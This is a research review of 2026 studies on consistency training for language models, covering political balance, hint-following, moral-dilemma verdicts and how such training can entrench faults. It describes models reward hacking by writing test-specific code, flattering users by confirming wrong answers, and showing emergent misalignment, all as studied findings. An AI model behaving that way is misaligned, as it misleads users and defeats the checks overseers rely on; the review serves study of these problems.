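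The model should treat both topics in such a pair the same way, including in its tone, caveats and willingness to help, though the answers shouldn't be identical because the topics differ. Phan and colleagues measured this with two scores. *Sentiment consistency* is high when a model judge finds no difference in framing between the two answers. *Helpfulness consistency* is the average of separate ratings of how fully each answer responds to the request.

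The training rewards both balance and helpfulness because a model can easily do well on one alone. It could hedge equally on every topic, which is balanced but useless, or argue eagerly for whatever each user wants, which is helpful but one-sided each time. Some prompts reward direct, substantive help. On the others, the reward is a balance score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced answer that says nothing useful gets no reward.

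With about 500 prompts of each kind, sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% in Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and helpfulness consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, scored 38.0% and 76.3%. One model provided the training rewards and a different one judged these results, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned to score well with one judge.

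The training also affected a very different kind of judgment. Phan and colleagues asked the model to choose between outcomes benefiting different groups, and used its choices to estimate how much it valued the lives of each group's members. Before training, it valued the lives of all four non-white groups in the test less than those of white people. Afterwards, all four were much closer to equal. It also valued people more equally across religions and political orientations, and did the same for public figures.

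This is better evidence about moral generalization than the sycophancy tests, because few people would dispute that lives of different races count equally, and the model wasn't trained to compare lives. But it comes from one model. That model was compared only with itself before training, so we can't tell how much of the change came from consistency rather than the rest of the training.

The way the training defines balance could also introduce bias. For each topic, Phan and colleagues had a model write one left-leaning and one right-leaning reference answer. The reward is highest for answers halfway between these references, and the training doesn't directly compare the two answers in a pair. If the left-leaning reference is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the halfway point will be to the right of centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any such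 imbalance.

An answer exactly halfway between two sides of a dispute is misleading when one side has much better evidence. Phan and colleagues also note that the middle position on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. Although the training targeted how the model treats topics and not its opinions, the model's own preferences between policies also became more centrist. A developer who uses this method to make a model fair may therefore also change which policies it favours.

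### Does the model learn when an opinion matters?

A developer can reduce many of these harms with better data or gentler training, but one comes from the training objective itself. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models on factual questions with four consistency methods, including bias-augmented and activation training. Each training question came with a hint from the user, such as "I believe the answer is B." They then measured how much the training had reduced the influence of correct hints and of wrong hints.

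Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. On questions that a model answered wrongly without help, the drop in how often it followed correct hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints, depending on the method. General accuracy on the test questions fell by at most 5 points, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions and wrong hints would have thought the training mostly worked.

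This result fits the formula, because a model minimizes the loss by giving the same answer with and without the hint, whether or not the hint is right. Only 239 of the 1,213 hints in the training data were correct, so the data did little to counter this. A larger share of correct hints would not be enough by itself, because the target would still be the answer the model gave without the hint. When Gupta and colleagues used the correct answers to choose better targets for bias-augmented training, both correct and wrong hints kept more of their influence.

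The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. Every hint in training came before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal states reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. Varying the hint's position during bias-augmented training made that method work on hints at the end, but in one model it halved the effect on hints that came first.

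Some of the benefit may not come from consistency. As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models on their own answers without any hints. This reduced hint-following in one model by two-thirds as much as bias-augmented training did, but increased it in the other.

Both models are small and answered without reasoning first. Gupta and colleagues cite a similar result for two larger reasoning models, which, after equivalent training, agreed less with users who suggested the right answer. The problem also extends beyond consistency training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared models with and without simple measures against sycophancy, such as an added instruction. The models that adopted users' false claims less often also tended to adopt true ones less often, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*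 (2026) reports that giving in to pressure and responding to evidence rely on overlapping parts of a network. Even training models to resist pressure and respond to evidence at the same time often improved one at the expense of the other.

These results support the idea that sycophancy partly comes from a useful habit of learning from what users say, but they don't show that the two are inseparable. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment that made hints correct half the time and rewarded models for giving the right answer. Those models resisted wrong hints and still performed well when the hint was right.

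Applying this to moral advice would be harder, because the reward depends on knowing the right answer. A developer would need a substitute for the right answer, such as a panel's verdicts. The substitute would have to cover both cases where the user's opinion should change the advice, such as a choice between two careers, and cases where it shouldn't.

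## Do more consistent models judge better?

If nothing else changes, removing an order effect can change a model's average accuracy by at most half its rate of inconsistency. Suppose one of a dilemma's two options is right. A model that changes its choice when the options swap places is right in one order and wrong in the other. If training makes the choice stable, the model will be right in both orders or wrong in both. Stabilizing the verdicts on 8% of dilemmas could therefore raise or lower average accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

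Whether greater consistency makes a model more accurate depends on which answers it settles on. Three sets of experiments from 2026 provide evidence on this, but none of the researchers trained a model to give consistent moral verdicts and then compared its verdicts on unfamiliar cases with a panel's.

### Learning to argue

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Marius De Kuthy Meurers and two colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue better also judges better. They trained a small version of Google's open model Gemma 4 on dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*.

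A larger Gemma model found 185 dilemmas in the novels and wrote the two conflicting duties in each as logical formulas. A program then checked whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both. For example, someone with no money can steal bread for a starving child or obey the law, but not both. Of these dilemmas, 156 passed, but the check doesn't show which duty matters more.

The small model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five moral theories, writing eight answers for each. It judged its own answers by comparing all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Training rewarded the answers that won the most comparisons.

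The training therefore never directly rewarded the model for giving the same verdict on two versions of a dilemma, so any improvement in consistency was a by-product of learning to argue.

### Firmer verdicts, but not better ones

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then used three tests not used in training: 680 ambiguous dilemmas, 1,391 posts asking for advice about everyday conflicts, and 709 fables with five possible morals each.

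| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training cut order effects by more than half, but the model was almost as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story. The researchers measured this with two versions of each conflict, one from each side. A sycophantic model might tell each flatmate that the other is being unreasonable about the washing-up. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat this as a failure of validity, but it is also an inconsistency, because the two verdicts can't both be right.

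A reply accepts the user's framing when it takes a doubtful assumption for granted, for example by advising a user on how to respond to a friend's "betrayal" when the friend only missed a party. The figures in the table come from the small model's assessment of its own replies. When a larger Gemma model assessed the same replies, the rates were much higher, at 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. The rate increased after training under both judges.

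The trained model's advice also sounded more certain. It used "must" and "should" more often under all five moral theories, and the share of indirect or hedged advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on whatever premises the user supplies. That would explain why its advice became firmer and easier to steer, but they have not tested this.

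The improvement in consistency did not carry over to a different task. When the model chose the better of two human-written arguments, its preference changed with their order 29.9% of the time before training and 38.5% afterwards.

### Did consistency cause the loss of accuracy?

The main model's drop of 3.1 percentage points on the fables probably came mostly from the training method, not from greater consistency. Another version of the experiment directly trained the model's reasoning as well as its final answers. The resulting model's verdicts were about as consistent as the main model's, but it scored 2.1 points higher on the fables.

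Because consistency was a by-product, the experiment can't show what training for it directly would have done. It does show that a developer can't infer better judgment from a drop in order effects. The evidence comes from one small model, trained once in each version of the experiment. Finding the intended moral of a fable is also a different skill from advising someone in a quarrel, so the lower score may not mean worse advice.

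Putting four worked examples in the prompt made the untrained model even more consistent. With examples chosen to counter the effects of presentation, its verdict changed with the order of the options in only 2.1% of ambiguous dilemmas. Arbitrary examples also helped, lowering the rate to 4.3%.

For the advice posts, the researchers used a different set of examples, chosen to discourage sycophancy. The model then sided with the storyteller 26.8% of the time, down from 45.3%, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%. Arbitrary examples raised acceptance to 81.4%. With the examples used for the dilemmas, the model called 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without examples. A model that declines to choose in both orders hasn't contradicted itself, so some of the gain in consistency may have come from avoiding a verdict.

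### One moral theory or several?

A model can also be consistent in the principles behind its verdicts, for example by always reasoning as a utilitarian. Value pluralists would expect this to make some judgments worse. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested the effect in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, using 100 moral scenarios and six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each model reasoned either in set steps or freely, and could use either any moral theories or only one. The table gives the share of answers that matched the scenarios' existing labels.

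| | Free to mix theories | Held to one theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Reasoning in steps improved results by 7 percentage points when the models could mix theories, but not when they had to stay with one. This held for five of the six models.

The figures for a single theory are averages over five: Kant's ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement between people. One theory could have scored 61% while the other four averaged 51.5%, and the overall figure would still be 53.4%. The experiment therefore shows that mixing theories did better than imposing a single theory did on average, but not that it did better than imposing the best one.

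The labels also favour common opinion, because they come from collections of everyday moral judgments. If a utilitarian answer differs from what most people think, it counts as wrong even if utilitarianism is true. So a drop in accuracy could mean that a model judges worse, or only that it judges less conventionally.

Forcing a model to use one theory may also have different effects from letting it settle on one. Huang and colleagues examined this in about 3,600 pieces of four-step reasoning by GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. At each step, another model divided 100 points among the five theories according to how much the reasoning relied on them. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time.

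Models reached the labelled answer 63.8% of the time when the same theory led throughout their reasoning, compared with 61.8% when the leading theory changed at every step. This difference could easily be due to chance, and for Llama it was reversed. The leading theory usually received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a shift between two theories from 35 and 33 points to 33 and 35 counted as a change of theory, even though the reasoning would hardly have changed.

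### Resistance to persuasion

Sticking to one theory may still make a model harder to manipulate. Huang and colleagues took 40 pieces of reasoning from Llama and Qwen, half of which kept the same leading theory throughout, and tried three times to talk the model out of each verdict. The model changed its position in 88.3% of attempts when the leading theory had varied and in 68.3% when it had not.

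Two-thirds of this difference came from one kind of attack, which cited made-up studies about what produces the best outcomes. It succeeded 80% of the time against the varied reasoning and 40% against the stable reasoning. An appeal to a made-up consensus of ethicists worked almost every time against both. That message ended with a question about how the model would revise its judgment, which assumes that it should.

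The evidence is weaker than the reported *p*-value of 0.015 suggests. The statistical test treated all 120 attempts as independent, although three attempts targeted each piece of reasoning. The researchers also did not assign the stable reasoning at random. An easy case might lead a model both to use one theory throughout and to defend its verdict firmly. If so, making it use one theory on a hard case might not make it harder to persuade.

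### How training on agreement can entrench a mistake

Training a model on its own answers can make it more consistent and less accurate at the same time. Suppose a developer asks a model the same yes-or-no question three times and trains it to give the majority answer. If each answer has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The first term is the probability of exactly two wrong answers, and the second is the probability of three. If 60% of the model's answers are wrong, the majority is wrong 0.432 + 0.216 = 64.8% of the time, compared with 35.2% if 40% are wrong.

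Suppose training makes the model's error rate match the majority's, and the developer repeats the process. The last column below shows how often two answers to the same question agree.

| Rounds of training | Error rate, starting at 60% | Error rate, starting at 40% | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 52% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 54% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% | 59% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 68% |
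| 4 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 82% |

Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, so a developer who measured only consistency couldn't tell which model was getting worse. The worsening model shows *entrenchment*, in which training turns an error the model makes often into one it makes nearly every time.

Average accuracy can improve even as a model gets worse on some cases. Suppose the model starts with a 40% error rate on 70% of moral cases and a 60% error rate on the rest. After four rounds of training, its overall error rate has fallen from 46% to 34%, but its error rate on the second group has risen from 60% to 90%. If the cases in that group all involve users who favour the wrong option, training has made the model more accurate on average but much more sycophantic towards those users.

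### Consistency training on faulty models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what consistency training does to a model that already has a fault. They gave open models one of four faults by fine-tuning them on specially chosen examples:

- *Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that works only for the particular inputs in a test.
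- *Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the examples that produced it. Here the examples contained risky financial advice, and the test asked other questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
- Sycophancy here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The training examples showed the model confirming only correct answers, but it learned to confirm wrong ones too.
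- *Spurious correlation* means relying on an irrelevant clue. In this case, the model learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned ambience.

Africa and Mani trained each of four faults into five models of up to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds per model, and into two 70-billion-parameter models, using one seed each. This produced 108 faulty models. They measured how often each model showed its fault before and after consistency training.

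The comparison covered seven methods. In five, the model produced new answers for its own training. Depending on the method, it chose its most confident answer out of three, had a separate model rank answers it had generated in different ways, kept only answers that agreed across formats, revised a draft, or attached its own score to an answer. The other two, bias-augmented consistency training and activation consistency training, teach a model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it does to a clean one.

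### Less reward hacking, more sycophancy

The table shows how these last two methods changed the rate of each fault, averaged over 20 runs.

| Fault | Activation training | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

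Reward hacking fell in 39 of the 40 runs. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of the 20 runs with activation training. It fell in 7 of the 20 runs with bias-augmented training, so the average rise of 10 points in those runs could be due to chance. The changes in spurious correlation could also be due to chance.

The large falls in reward hacking may reflect a loss of general ability rather than better behavior. After these two methods, the models averaged 28% and 26% on a four-option general-knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. The paper's summaries of these scores conflict in places, but a loss this large would make a model less capable in general, including at exploiting flaws in a test. However, Irpan and colleagues found almost no loss of general knowledge when they used the same two approaches on other models.

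The five methods that produced new training answers had smaller effects. Four of them raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 to 7.8 points, and the fifth, which used a separate ranking model, lowered it by an average of 1.7. All five reduced reward hacking, by an average of 1.5 to 27.7 points.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens faults that stay the same. Sycophantic replies mostly followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. To check this, they compared answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one, which differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits the explanation, but comparing two models doesn't directly show how stable a fault is within one model.

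### When choosing the best answer makes errors more common

Some consistency methods generate several answers and train the model on the one with the highest score, which might be the model's own confidence. Africa and Mani prove when this makes a fault more common. Let *k* be the number of answers the method generates independently, and let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* is faulty. Their Proposition 3.2 has two parts:

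- If η(*s*) never falls as *s* rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and increasing *k* never lowers that probability.
- If η(*s*) never rises as *s* rises, the chosen answer is at most as likely to be faulty as a random one, and increasing *k* never raises that probability.

This is because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than one picked at random. If high scores are correlated with errors, selecting the highest score also tends to select errors.

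Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the probability of an error equals the score. A random answer is then wrong half the time. The probability that all *k* scores are below *s* is *s*<sup>*k*</sup>, so the highest score has density *ks*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. The chosen answer is wrong with probability

∫₀¹ *s* × *ks*<sup>*k*−1</sup> d*s* = *k*/(*k* + 1)

If the probability of an error is *s*, the chosen answer is wrong with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 75% for the best of three answers and 90% for the best of nine. If the probability of an error were 1 − *s* instead, the chosen answer would be wrong with probability 1/(*k* + 1), or 25% and 10% in the same two cases. A sycophantic model's confidence could be a score that rises with the probability of an error, because the model might be most confident when it agrees with the user.

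In the experiments, however, scores were usually only weakly related to errors. For reward hacking in one of the 70-billion-parameter models, the error rate varied only between 47% and 56% across ten groups of answers sorted by score. If it had risen steadily with the score over that range, choosing the highest-scoring of three answers would have raised the error rate by only about 2 percentage points. Reward hacking in the two largest models rose by an average of 23 points, so selection by score can't account for most of the increase.

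Africa and Mani instead attribute most of the effects to a shift in the training data. The new examples differ as a group from those that created the fault, and training on them can change the model's behaviour whichever answer the method picks. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, training on one unselected answer per question reduced reward hacking by 15 to 22 points, and choosing among more answers usually reduced it less.

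The source of the answers also mattered. Replacing half of them with answers from another 8-billion-parameter Llama model doubled the average reduction in reward hacking, from 19.5 to 39.0 points. Replacing half with answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated the reduction, which fell from 24.9 to 2.4 points. Africa and Mani say they do not yet have a complete causal explanation.

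### Why did sycophancy increase?

As a control, Africa and Mani had four of the models write one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next word, and trained them on those answers without selecting or revising them. Reward hacking fell by an average of 7.1 points, emergent misalignment by 0.8, and sycophancy by 0.7. Ordinary training on a model's own answers may therefore explain much of the improvement in the first two faults, but not the rise in sycophancy.

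They conclude that choosing or revising the answers contributes to that rise in sycophancy. A further test supports this: when a separate reward model chose the training answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. But for sycophancy, error also barely changed with score, so Proposition 3.2 doesn't explain how selection would cause the increase. Among the five methods that produce new answers, the largest increase, 7.8 points, came from having the model revise a draft, which involves no choice between answers. The comparison with the control is also uncertain, because only one method raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did, and most of the methods used random sampling, which the control did not.

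The effect on sycophancy depended heavily on the model's earlier training. The five methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by an average of 0.2 points in the version that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the human feedback used in that tuning. Since most people use tuned models, the larger figure probably exaggerates the risk for an ordinary chatbot, but it matters to developers who apply consistency training before that tuning.

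Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy with bias-augmented and activation training, and Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models, which usually answer clean prompts well, while the faulty models' answers to clean prompts often contained the fault.

This explanation fits the arithmetic of entrenchment, but how it applies to these math problems is less obvious. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives no opinion for the model to agree with. The wrapped prompt proposes the wrong answer, 14, and asks whether it is right. If the model answers the clean prompt correctly, with 7, copying that answer should make it less sycophantic. But the model might still respond to the clean prompt with a habitual confirmation, since it learned the fault from only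 about 20 examples.

Africa and Mani's implementation of the two methods may also have contributed. They compared the model's predictions or activations at the ends of the two prompts, but in this example the prompts end with different words. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem in activation training by comparing activations only on text that both prompts shared.

The effect can also change direction with model size. In the smaller models, the five methods that produce new answers reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, although the researchers trained each combination only once. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for faults again afterwards, on a model of the size the developer plans to release.
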